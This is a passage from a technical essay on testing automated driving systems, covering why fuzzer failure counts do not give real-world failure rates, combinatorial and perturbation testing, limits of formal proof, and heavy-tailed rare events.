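A failure can also depend on chance, since CARLA may produce different sensor data for the same situation. This matters more for a fuzzer than for a fixed suite because a fuzzer keeps the failures and discards the rest. Suppose a fuzzer tries 1,000 scenarios once each, and each has a 1% chance of failing at random. It will report about ten failures, but if the tester runs those ten scenarios once more, the expected number of failures is 0.1. DriveFuzz can record and replay the messages between modules, which helps an engineer diagnose a run, but measuring how often a scenario fails requires new simulations.

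The labels on failures can be wrong too. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran DriveFuzz on Autoware 1,000 times, and 169 runs triggered at least one oracle. They then checked the 169 by hand, found that DriveFuzz had recorded the wrong combination of labels for 13, and marked 19 as uncertain. Even if those two groups do not overlap, more than 80% of the runs were labeled correctly. They checked only the kind of failure, so the audit does not show how many of the 169 were realistic or Autoware's fault.

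The audited failures are also unevenly spread across types. Of the 169 failed runs, 150 have a red-light label, 76 a lane label, 23 a collision label and 10 an immobility label, and some have several. Kim and colleagues had traced Autoware's red-light violations to a fault that stopped it from assigning meaning to the traffic lights it detected. If one such fault caused most of the 150, fixing it would remove most of the failures. Either way, 169 failures in 1,000 runs does not mean that Autoware fails on 17% of trips.

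The result also depends on how much detail the simulator models. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran each of 592 scenarios in a simple simulator and a detailed one. The simple simulators give the driving system exact positions and approximate the car's motion, while the detailed ones model the physics more fully. The pass or fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a Python version of Autoware, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. But only 1.7% of all the scenarios, or about ten, failed in both simulators, so nearly all the matching results were passes.

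Sorokin and colleagues also sampled scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and ran them in the detailed one. In the samples they report, 20% of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed. A pass in a simple simulator is therefore weak evidence. The detailed simulator is probably closer to reality, but a failure that occurs in both simulators may still not occur on a road.

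### Possible, realistic and likely

A tester who has confirmed a failure still needs to know whether it could happen in traffic, and how often. Researchers often use "realistic" to cover three different properties:

| Event in the simulator | Physically possible | Realistic | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parked van appears from nowhere, 5 m ahead | No | No | No |
| Three cars take turns to swerve at the ego vehicle and never brake | Yes | No | No |
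| A driver whose car has broken down walks along a motorway | Yes | Yes | No |
| The car ahead brakes for a red light | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An event is physically possible if it obeys the laws of motion. It is realistic if the people in it behave as real people might in their position. It is likely if it happens often in the operational design domain.

DriveFuzz's limits on distance and speed mostly serve to keep scenarios physically possible. Kim and colleagues deliberately allow unusual events, including a person on a motorway, which is sensible in a tool for finding bugs. Naziri and colleagues go further and call the scenarios from their tool, Foresee, "valid and realistic by design" because they stay within what CARLA allows. But one of Foresee's mutations gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle from the simulator's full range. CARLA can simulate the result, but that does not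 mean a driver would ever steer that way.

A failure's likelihood is hard to judge from a single run, because traffic will almost never reproduce that run exactly. The tester has to estimate the probability of the whole failure mode, meaning all the situations that fail for the same reason. For Autoware's collision with a stationary vehicle during a turn, that requires knowing how often vehicles partly block a junction and how often those vehicles stand within the 66 cm band where Autoware hits them. A fuzzer can help find the edges of that band, but the frequencies have to come from traffic data.

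### One failure found 90 times and another found 10 times

Suppose a fuzzer reports 100 crashes, and an engineer traces them to two failure modes. In mode A, two lorries box in the ego vehicle in thick fog while a third vehicle runs a red light and crosses its path. In mode B, the ego vehicle turns right and clips a delivery van that partly blocks the junction.

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
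| Crashes in the fuzzer's output | 90 | 10 |
| Probability per trip | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Expected crashes in ten million trips | 0.01 | 100 |

Repairing A would remove 90% of the fuzzer's crashes but only about 0.01% of those in traffic, while repairing B would remove 10% of the fuzzer's crashes and almost all of those in traffic. Ranking repairs by the fuzzer's counts would put A first, which is the wrong order unless a crash in mode A is at least 10,000 times as harmful as one in mode B.

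A fuzzer like DriveFuzz could easily produce this imbalance. It adds another object in every cycle, so much of its testing takes place in crowded scenes. Hard braking and small distances also lower the score well before a mode A crash, which guides the search towards that mode. In mode B, the car turns gently and doesn't brake, so only the shrinking distance to the van guides the search.

Sorokin and colleagues' results show how much the share of failed tests can vary for the same driving system. They tested Autoware Mini with four versions of a search that each evaluated scenarios differently. They ran each version six times and counted only failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator.

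| Search | Failed tests, emergency braking | Failed tests, cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 2% | 0% |
| Detailed simulator only | 20% | 40% |
| Detailed simulator, plus a model that predicts some results | 55% | 10% |
| SimFusion, which chooses a simulator for each scenario | 60% | 58% |

The share of tests that failed also varied between repetitions of the same search. With the detailed simulator alone, one emergency-braking search found 32 failures in 320 tests (10%) and another found 150 in 380 (39%). The oracle for these tests counted a failure whenever the car was still moving within 1 m of the pedestrian, so a failure was not necessarily a crash.

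### Why nobody can simply correct the counts

Correcting afterwards for failures that the fuzzer makes too common is circular if the correction factors come from the probabilities that the tester is trying to find. Suppose the 100 crashes came from 1,000 runs, each standing for one trip. Mode A then occurred in 9% of runs, which is 90 million times its frequency in traffic, and Mode B occurred in 1%, which is 1,000 times its frequency in traffic. Dividing each share by its factor gives back 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but the factors were calculated from those same two probabilities.

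To estimate a failure rate from the counts, the tester needs to know, for every run, the probability of that situation in traffic and the probability that the search would generate it. The ratio of the first to the second is the importance weight used in rare-event simulation. Ordinary fuzzers usually provide neither probability.

Most fuzzers don't give a scenario's probability in traffic because they have no base distribution. DriveFuzz draws a pedestrian's position or a puddle's friction from a range that its designers or users chose, and that range does not show how often such pedestrians and puddles occur.

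The probability that a fuzzer will test a given scenario is hard to calculate because each step depends on earlier results. Suppose a fuzzer tries ten random cut-in gaps between 30 and 50 m, keeps the one in which the cars came closest, and changes it by up to 1 m for the next run. If the ego vehicle always brakes correctly, the cars will come closest at the shortest gap, so the next run will usually be near 32 m. If the ego vehicle has a fault at around 45 m, and one of the ten gaps falls there, the next run will be near 45 m. The probability of testing a 45 m gap therefore depends on faults that the tester does not yet know about. DriveFuzz repeats this selection in every cycle, with a new object in the scene each time.

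An adaptive search can avoid this problem if its designer makes it record the probability of every draw, given the results so far, and always leave some chance of drawing any situation that occurs in traffic. With a base distribution as well, the tester could weight the results correctly. But the designer has to build this in from the start. If a fuzzer only makes small changes to its worst scenario, large parts of the space have no chance of coming up in the next run, and weighting can't correct for situations the search could not reach.

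### Why an empty search gives no bound

A week of fuzzing without a failure would be evidence that failures are rare if each run were an independent draw from the base distribution, because every run would then have the same chance of failing as a real trip. But when a fuzzer concentrates its search on one region, its results give no information about the others, however long it runs.

The planner with two braking profiles illustrates this. With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the other car at 15 m/s, the planner crashes at every gap between about 32.5 and 39.6 m. Suppose a fuzzer searches gaps from 30 to 50 m and starts at 30 m, where the planner brakes hard and stays almost 4 m clear of the other car. The fuzzer changes the gap by up to 1 m at a time and accepts the change only if the cars come closer together. A gap of 31 m leaves almost 5 m, so the fuzzer rejects it. After a million runs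 it still has not found the fault, which begins only 2.5 m above the starting gap. If real cut-ins at these speeds had gaps spread evenly between 30 and 50 m, 36% would end in a crash.

Practical fuzzers restart from new seeds partly to avoid this trap, and a single restart at 35 m would expose the fault. But even with restarts, the tester doesn't know what share of real traffic involves conditions the search still hasn't tried.

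Naziri and colleagues tested whether another tool, Foresee, could find failures that DriveFuzz had missed. They ran DriveFuzz on 103 routes that InterFuser had driven without a failure and 111 that Transfuser had, and ran it again on the routes that still had no failures. Then they applied Foresee to the routes where DriveFuzz had found nothing. Foresee looks for near misses in a successful run, cuts out the few seconds around each one and tries small changes there. Adding it raised the number of failures found by up to 94%.

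Foresee also missed many failures. For InterFuser, Naziri and colleagues compared Foresee with an exhaustive version that tried changes around every second of every successful run. With ten-second clips, the exhaustive version found 233 collisions, and Foresee's best setting found 94 of them, or 40%. The exhaustive experiments took about 43 days of computing time, yet they covered only small changes to routes in one simulated town.

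A fuzzing run that finds no failures is still useful if the fuzzer has a good record of finding the kind of fault in question. Suppose it found nine out of ten faults that engineers had planted in the planner. If it then found nothing in the next version, that would be a reason to think similar faults are absent. It would not give a failure rate, because real faults may not resemble the planted ones and nobody knows how often traffic would trigger the faults that remain.

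### What better traffic and better searches repair

One response is to replace the scripted vehicles with naturalistic traffic, like the drivers that O'Kelly and colleagues modelled on motorway recordings. This mainly makes the scenarios more realistic, since the modelled drivers brake and change lanes more or less as people do. It also provides a base distribution, so a tester who draws situations from it at random can estimate a failure probability. If a fuzzer picks out the most dangerous situations instead, the failures become more believable, but their count still isn't a failure rate. The models are also probably least reliable for reckless driving, because recordings contain little of it.

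A tester with a base distribution can also search for the most likely failure, which is the situation x with the highest probability under P₀ among those where f(x) ≤ γ. A crash that follows from ordinary driving therefore ranks above one that requires several people to do something very strange. In the example with two modes, a successful search would return the delivery van, even if the fuzzer had found the lorries in the fog nine times as often. Corso and colleagues treat this as a separate task from falsification and probability estimation.

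This improves the order of repairs, but the probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total failure probability. Suppose mode B consists of one situation with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and a third mode, C, consists of a thousand situations, each with a probability of 10⁻⁷. The search returns B, because no single situation in C is as likely. But C's total probability is 10⁻⁴, so it would cause ten times as many crashes.

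Lu and colleagues' DynNPC addresses the question of fault by making its scripted vehicles follow rules. These vehicles choose their manoeuvres during the run, in response to traffic lights and the ego vehicle's behaviour, and they may yield, overtake or drive aggressively. A scripted vehicle may slow down in front of the ego vehicle only if there is at least 30 m between them, and it must show its brake lights. If it accelerates behind the ego vehicle in the same lane, it may not go faster than the ego vehicle.

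Lu and colleagues compared DynNPC with four other fuzzers, including AV-Fuzzer and AutoFuzz, in tests of Apollo. The share of reported violations that the ego vehicle had caused was 125% higher on average for DynNPC. If another fuzzer's share were 20%, DynNPC's would be 45%. DynNPC also found at least 40% more distinct patterns of such violations, and found the first one in 82% less time. This is a large improvement for a developer who has to sort through the reports by hand.

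DynNPC also searches for failures instead of sampling ordinary driving, so a higher share of violations caused by the ego vehicle does not mean that Apollo causes more of its crashes in traffic. DynNPC's rules also exclude some real dangers from its tests. They do not let a scripted vehicle speed up to catch the ego vehicle from behind, so DynNPC would probably have missed that Autoware does not respond to a car about to hit it from the rear.

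## Why the space of driving situations cannot be exhausted

Fixed suites and fuzzers leave most driving situations untested, and even a large computing budget is not enough to run them all. Simple arithmetic shows that even a single traffic conflict has too many variations. Some methods get more out of each run, and formal proof needs no runs, but each depends on a list or a model that somebody has to write first.

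### Ten parameters at ten levels

The motorway cut-in had three parameters: the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. A more realistic version might add the duration of the lane change, the lane width, the curve of the road, the grip of its surface, the rain, the height of the sun and the distance to the car behind. If each of these ten parameters takes ten values, there are 10¹⁰ concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds per run, 1,000 simulators working in real time need

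10¹⁰ × 30 s / 1,000 = 3 × 10⁸ s

which is about 9.5 years. Two more parameters at ten levels make it about 950 years. Keeping the ten parameters but using 20 levels instead of ten multiplies the work by 2¹⁰, which gives about 9,700 years. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time only pays for two extra parameters, and the whole count starts again when the developer changes the software. The term for this growth in *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function* (2024) is "parameter space explosion".

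Ten parameters are few for a research simulator. In the motorway simulation by O'Kelly and colleagues, each vehicle starts with a position along its lane, a position across it, a heading and a speed. For six vehicles that makes 24 numbers, and another 404 describe how the other drivers behave. Ten levels for each of the 24 starting values alone would give 10²⁴ scenarios.

### What the grid leaves out

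Even a completed grid has gaps between its points. Autoware hit a stationary vehicle when the distance fell within a 66 cm band starting at 14.6 m. A grid that tests distances every 2 m from 10 to 28 m would miss this band because it tests 14 m and then 16 m.

A grid of starting values also leaves out what people do during the run. If three road users each decide once a second whether to carry on, brake, accelerate, move left or move right, ten seconds of traffic contain 5³⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²¹. Many of these would look almost the same to a human driver, but a tester can't discard the near-duplicates without knowing which differences affect the driving system.

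A scenario grid contains only the kinds of things someone listed, even with finer steps and longer sequences. If the parameter "obstacle" has ten values and none of them is a ladder, no run will include a ladder. How much this matters depends on how often unlisted things turn up in traffic.

### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few parameters instead of every combination of all of them. In a t-way suite, any t parameters take every possible combination of their values in at least one run. Testers call such a list of runs a covering array. For three parameters with two values each, there are eight combinations, but four runs cover all the pairs:

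| Run | Road | Light | Crossing the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Pedestrian |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Cyclist |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Cyclist |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Pedestrian |

A scenario suite could include a wet road at night, a cyclist on a wet road and a cyclist at night, but not a cyclist on a wet road at night. It would then miss a crash that happens only when all three conditions are present.

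The saving grows with the number of parameters. Two parameters at ten levels have 100 pairs of values, and a run can contain only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 100 runs. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 1,000. Extra parameters add relatively few runs, because each run covers one pair of values for every two parameters at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs at ten values each, which has 10²⁰ combinations. One tool covers all its pairs in 180 runs, which would take 90 minutes on a single simulator at 30 seconds per run. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination of four values would take about 20,000 runs. At the same rate, those would take about a week.

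The planner with two braking profiles crashes at gaps of about 32.5 to 39.6 m when the cars travel at 30 and 15 m/s. If a suite uses ten evenly spaced gaps from 30 to 50 m, three of them fall inside that band. A suite that covers all pairs (t = 2) must include a run with those two speeds, but that run could use any of the ten gaps, so it may miss the crash. A suite that covers all triples (t = 3) is certain to include the crash. Covering all triples would therefore have found a fault that the original 27 scenarios missed, but only because the suite used more than three gaps.

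The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the situation into parameters. Suppose a test has ten pedestrian speeds, ten pedestrian starting points and ten ego speeds. If the tester treats the pedestrian's speed and starting point as separate parameters, 100 runs may be enough to cover all pairs of values. If the tester combines them into one parameter with 100 values, covering all pairs takes at least 1,000 runs and tests every triple of the original values. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes the same point about tests for models that answer questions about images. Readers therefore need the list of parameters and values to interpret a report that a suite covers "all pairs".

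### The evidence that a few factors are enough

As *TestifAI* (2026) notes, combinatorial testing assumes that most failures need only a small number of factors. The evidence for this comes mainly from ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies:

- In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions.
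- In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, pairs detected over 80% of two classes of flaw but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

No failure in the reviewed software needed more than six conditions. This pattern is useful, but it covers only failures that somebody noticed and managed to describe. The medical study started with 342 recalls, but 233 lacked the information needed to count the conditions. Failures that depend on many conditions are harder to reproduce, so they may be more common among those 233.

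Kuhn and colleagues call the testing effectively exhaustive only if the variables have a few discrete values and the software does not depend on complex sequences of events. For continuous variables, the tester has to divide the range into classes and assume that one value represents its whole class. They also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software that depends on sequences of events. A driving system has continuous inputs, runs in real time and depends on sequences of events.

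NIST, the US national metrology laboratory, is more confident. Its page *Autonomous Systems* recommends testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations for high assurance. If each variable has ten levels, covering the 7-way combinations takes at least ten million runs, or about three and a half days on the 1,000 simulators. Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle. NIST accepts in *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* that the method doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

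NIST illustrates the method with a fatal crash that it describes as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Investigators identified these factors after they knew what had happened. To find the failure in advance, a tester would have had to list all four factors, with values close enough to those of the crash.

### Combinatorial tests of emergency braking

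Evidence from driving is thinner. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, tested two prototypes of automatic emergency braking in simulation. They based their parameters on seven Euro NCAP scenario classes and allowed up to three vehicles and two pedestrians. Covering all pairs took 978 runs, and covering all triples took 21,418. They also ran ten sets of random tests and ten sets from a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and mutates its most dangerous scenarios. Two kinds of crash were particularly hard to find:

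| Method | Total runs per system | Prototype 1: crashes into the vehicle ahead | Prototype 2: frontal crashes with the second pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 978 | 0 | 1 |
| All triples | 21,418 | 2 | 286 |
| Random | 9,780 | 1 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 9,957 and 9,417 | 5 | 0 |

For the first prototype, the suite of pairs missed the crash into the vehicle ahead and the suite of triples found it. But random testing found that crash about as often per run, roughly once in 10,000, so the suite of triples could have found it just by having more runs. The second prototype gives better evidence for the method. Random tests produced no pedestrian crashes there, but would have produced about 130 at the rate seen in the suite of triples. Klück and colleagues attribute such differences to systematic coverage of the input space.

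They also leave open how many factors are required for driving systems. *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing* (Kluck, Wotawa and colleagues, 2021) found, again for two emergency-braking systems, that producing critical scenarios with high probability required interactions of at least four parameters. The 2023 experiment described only moving objects and left out the road and its equipment, so covering every triple did not test the effects of bends, junctions or signs.

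Given a good list of parameters and values, combinatorial testing finds real faults. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that ComOpT, a combinatorial scenario generator, exposed numerous failures in Apollo. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) combines covering arrays for discrete parameters with falsification for continuous ones, which reduces the problem of untested values between the chosen levels. But some newer coverage measures don't count combinations larger than pairs. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores a set of simulated drives by the share of single categories and the share of category pairs it contains, so a set could get full marks with many triples missing.

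### Varying an input within a small radius

Another approach, local perturbation testing, starts from one input with a known correct answer and examines its surroundings. For a network that labels camera images, the requirement is

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r

- x is the original image, for example one that the network correctly labels "pedestrian".
- x′ is an altered version.
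- d measures the difference between them, such as the largest change in the brightness of any pixel.
- r is the radius, the largest difference the tester allows.

A tester can check the requirement on many altered images, or an analyst can try to prove it for all of them. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, call this property local robustness. They report that proving even simple input-output constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast in the worst case as the network grows. The methods they surveyed either handled small networks or computed approximate bounds. Later tools may handle larger networks, but O'Kelly and colleagues raise two objections that do not depend on network size.

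One difficulty is that a small change in the scene often should change what the car does. A traffic light that turns from red to green changes a tiny part of the image and reverses the correct action. Small physical changes can matter as much. In the earlier cut-in calculation, a car closing at 15 m/s needed 21.6 m to avoid a crash by braking. With a gap of 22 m it should brake, but at 21 m braking alone is not enough and it may have to swerve. A test that assumes the same correct action at both distances would accept the wrong behaviour at one of them.

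O'Kelly and colleagues also doubt that small neighbourhoods cover a meaningful part of the possible inputs. In the ten-parameter cut-in, a neighbourhood that spans a tenth of each parameter's range fills 0.1¹⁰ of the space, so filling all of it takes 10¹⁰ neighbourhoods, as many as the grid had points. A million neighbourhoods, each with a perfect proof, would cover at most 0.01% of the space. Larger neighbourhoods cover more, but the correct answer is more likely to change somewhere inside them.

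The objections don't apply equally to every perturbation. Camera noise or a slight change in brightness should not cause a network to mistake a pedestrian for a shadow, and a network that makes this mistake has a fault worth repairing. Perturbation testing is a sound way to check for such faults, but it covers the range of traffic situations poorly.

### Why formal proof does not settle the matter

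A proof can cover infinitely many situations without checking each one, but no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it will ever reach a crash. A car is a hybrid system because it mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions. The continuous variables in such a system can serve as the memory of an arbitrary computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever reach a given state.

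Undecidability concerns the whole class, so it doesn't prevent an engineer from verifying one particular system. But according to O'Kelly and colleagues, efficient algorithms exist only for restricted classes of driving systems. Manufacturers also increasingly use software and hardware for which they lack the internal model a verifier needs.

Specifying correct driving is a separate difficulty. Even "stop at a red light" has exceptions. A police officer may wave the car through, an ambulance behind may need room, the light may be broken, or an out-of-control truck may be approaching from behind. Each of these four circumstances can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and ten circumstances would give 1,024. A complete specification needs an agreed answer for each combination. O'Kelly and colleagues describe correctness in driving as a concept defined by its exceptions, many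 of which depend on personal values.

A shorter specification such as "never cause a crash" needs a similar list of exceptions to determine who is to blame. If the specification omits one, engineers can validly prove that a car meets it even though the car behaves badly. This seems the harder obstacle to overcome, because faster computers and better algorithms might let engineers prove more, but engineers would still have to decide what the car should do.

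### Where proof works

Proof works well on simplified models, as the earlier cut-in formula shows. If the car ahead holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes as the formula assumes, the cars never touch at any gap larger than the formula gives. This holds for every closing speed and gap, including values between grid points. With braking at 6 m/s² and a closing speed of 15 m/s, the required gap is 26.3 m. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the required gap grows to 35.6 m. A car that still assumed 6 m/s² would treat a 30 m gap as safe and crash, even though the formula's algebra is correct.

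An engineer can also have the car carry out the proof as it drives. A runtime check calculates where other road users could be in the next few moments and rejects any plan that might lead to a collision. If another car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s² and accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², it will cover between 6 and 11.5 m in the next second. The self-driving car can carry out its plan if it stays clear of everywhere the other car could be and still has a safe way to stop afterwards. Otherwise it switches to a fallback manoeuvre it has already checked. O'Kelly and colleagues cite 2014 work of this kind by Althoff and Dolan.

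A runtime check deals only with the present situation, so nobody has to list every possible situation in advance. But it depends on perception and on assumptions about how other people will behave. When Apollo lost the pedestrian for a few frames, a runtime check would have missed the pedestrian too. Assuming that others might do a wider range of things makes the check safer but can leave the car waiting at a junction for a long time.

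Engineers have also verified microprocessors, which have no continuous motion to model. NIST's *Autonomous Systems Assurance* (2016) treats formal verification as inapplicable to self-driving cars. That view is reasonable for a complete car in open traffic but too sweeping for its parts.

### Whether a finite list of scenario classes is enough

Some people will object that this counting overstates how varied traffic is. Roads consist of a few basic layouts, and most conflicts are about who should give way. The four scenario types that Li and colleagues use (merging, changing lanes, crossing with yield signs, and crossing with traffic lights) could be the start of a complete list. A long drive would then be a sequence of elementary situations, each of which the developer could test thoroughly.

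Most of the 10¹⁰ grid points are variations on one conflict, as the objection says, but a short list of classes doesn't make each class small. Li and colleagues found irregular failures within single classes, and their method for dividing a class into regions works only for autopilots that are rational and determinate. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines UN R157, a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping that considers three scenario types: cut-in, cut-out and a braking vehicle ahead. The regulation gives no reasons for its choice of parameters. Removing parameters makes a class easier to cover but discards information that may affect the result.

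Combining the classes makes the number of cases large again. If there were 20 elementary conflicts, two could overlap in 190 ways and three in 1,140, and a drive through five in a row could follow 3.2 million different sequences. The timing between conflicts would still vary continuously. A system that passes each conflict separately may fail when a cyclist appears halfway through a merge, or when the car enters a junction while still braking for an earlier conflict. A developer who wants to rely on separate tests has to show that such interactions don't matter.

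The list is also much shorter because Li and colleagues test only nominal conditions, with clear road markings, no temporary construction sites, no equipment failures and other road users who obey the traffic rules. That scope is reasonable for finding design faults, but a car on public roads will also meet the excluded cases.

The objection is much stronger for a narrow operational design domain. A shuttle that drives a single 2 km route at 20 km/h passes a limited number of junctions, and its developer could walk the route and write down every planned conflict. With a regular enough autopilot and a runtime check for surprises, a finite set of tests might support a strong claim about those conflicts. In larger domains, developers keep adding to the list. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is a study of several companies whose practitioners described extending their collections with road data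 and generated scenarios but reported no established method for deciding when a collection covers enough.

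## Why rare and unlisted events keep appearing

Developers who keep extending a scenario collection hope that they will eventually stop finding new kinds of problems. They usually drive until something goes wrong, fix the cause and drive on. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this routine may never make a car acceptably safe, because surprises may have a heavy tail. In a heavy tail, each kind of event is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a large share of the total probability.

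### Two worlds with the same failure rate

Suppose a car runs into a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles on average. Suppose also that engineers successfully fix each kind of surprise the first time it happens, where a "kind" is a set of situations that a single repair fixes.

A total rate of 10⁻⁴ surprises per mile could come from 100 kinds of surprise, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per mile, or from ten million kinds, each with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ per mile.

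| Miles driven | 100 kinds: repaired so far | 100 kinds: surprises per mile | Ten million kinds: repaired so far | Ten million kinds: surprises per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 63 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 million | 100 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Suppose a self-driving car meets a surprise once every 10,000 miles on average, all kinds of surprise are equally likely, and engineers fix each kind after it first appears. If there are 100 kinds, each comes up ten times on average in ten million miles. The chance that the car has missed a given kind is then e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and the remaining rate is one surprise every 220 million miles. If there are ten million kinds, the car has had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting any given one, so the rate has fallen by just 0.01%, even though the engineers have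 made ten times as many repairs. After the first 100,000 miles, the logs would have looked almost the same in both cases, with about ten surprises and few or no repeats.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman gave the example of a vehicle that meets one surprise per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times and engineers may fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testing reveals 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

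Both examples assume that repairs work. If one repair in ten had failed in the world with 100 kinds, the rate after ten million miles would be about 10⁻⁵ per mile, over 2,000 times the rate in the table. The engineers would get more chances to repair each remaining kind, since it would recur about once every million miles.

### Estimating what has not happened yet

The general formula for the rate of surprises from kinds the car has not yet met is

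U(n) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

- pᵢ is the probability per mile of kind i.
- (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is the chance that the car has driven n miles without meeting that kind.

A developer knows neither the probabilities nor the number of kinds. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gets round it with a simple count:

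U(n) ≈ N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of kinds met exactly once. It works because the expected value of N₁ is Σ n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost exactly n times U(n). If a car meets 1,000 kinds in ten million miles, each of them once, the estimate is 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 10⁻⁴ per mile. If it has met 100 kinds about ten times each, N₁ is probably zero, and so is the estimate. The true rate is then very low, but the estimate can't show how low.

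For this to work, the developer has to log each kind of situation every time it comes up, even after the repair, when the car handles it and nobody files a report. Otherwise, every kind that led to a repair appears to have happened only once.

Real kinds of event would not all be equally likely. A common assumption is that the frequency of the r-th most common kind falls as r⁻ᵃ. After n miles, the car has probably met most kinds with a probability above 1/n per mile and missed most of the rarer ones. The boundary lies at a rank proportional to n^(1/a). Adding up the probabilities beyond that rank gives an unseen share that shrinks as n^−(1−1/a).

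| a | Miles needed to halve the unseen share | Miles needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

When a fleet's total mileage grows from one million to 100 million miles, the rate of previously unseen events falls by 90% if a = 2, but only by about a third if a = 1.1. The argument therefore depends heavily on the value of a, which has to be estimated from traffic data.

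In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) apply the same ranking law to machine learning at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving systems. They add that the data are ambiguous, because a situation often allows several good ways to drive and a recording shows only one. They find that a network's error shrinks as n^(−(a−1)/(2a)), where n is now the amount of training data. At a = 1.25, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. They chose this value because it roughly reproduces how slowly large networks improve in practice, and it does not measure how often unusual events happen on roads.

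### Heavy tails in how hard drivers brake

"Heavy tail" can also describe a single measured quantity, such as how hard drivers brake. In that case, there is only one kind of event, and the tail describes how often extreme values occur.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, studied recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. They trained a neural network to predict each vehicle's next acceleration and the standard deviation around that prediction. Then they divided the prediction errors by the predicted standard deviation. The share of errors larger than s standard deviations closely followed a "shifted power law":

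P(error > s) = (1 + s/c)^(1/k)

Here c is a positive scale, and k is a negative number that sets how heavy the tail is. For data from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, c = 4.111 and k = −0.230. By this formula, 3.1% of errors exceed 5 standard deviations and 0.47% exceed 10, so doubling the threshold reduces the share by a factor of about seven. Under a normal distribution, which many traffic simulators use, the share would fall by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶.

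On average across the datasets, the normal distribution underestimated the probability of errors beyond 5 standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000. Part of that factor probably arises because the network predicted standard deviations that were too small. This must have happened in the MicroSimACC dataset, where the fitted law puts 21% of errors beyond 5 standard deviations, because mathematically no more than 4% of values can lie that far out. The evidence for a heavy tail remains even if the predictions were too small. If the true standard deviation in the Waymo data were twice the prediction, a normal distribution would still fall by a factor of about 20,000 over the range where the fitted law falls by a factor of seven.

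If a simulator's base distribution models braking with a normal distribution, it will produce far too few emergency stops and will probably underestimate the failure probability. Chen and colleagues report that their simulator, which uses the shifted power law, produced crash rates consistent with real ones without later correction. But better braking data do not add new kinds of event to a simulator, such as a ladder falling onto the road.

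### The curse of rarity

Even a single, well-understood kind of danger is hard to learn from if it seldom happens. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) use the phrase "curse of rarity" for the problem that most available data contain little information about the events that matter.

Suppose a network trains on a million clips of driving, and one of them shows a near-crash. Each clip nudges the network's settings. The nudges from ordinary clips are random, with a typical size of 1, while the near-crash gives a useful nudge of the same size. A million random nudges add up to about √1,000,000 = 1,000, which is far larger than the useful one. Liu and Feng prove more generally that if critical events make up a share ρ of the data, training on everything gives an estimate with at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that uses the critical events alone. The proof assumes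 that the nudges from ordinary clips average to zero and are about as large as those from critical clips, which Liu and Feng consider realistic mainly early in training.

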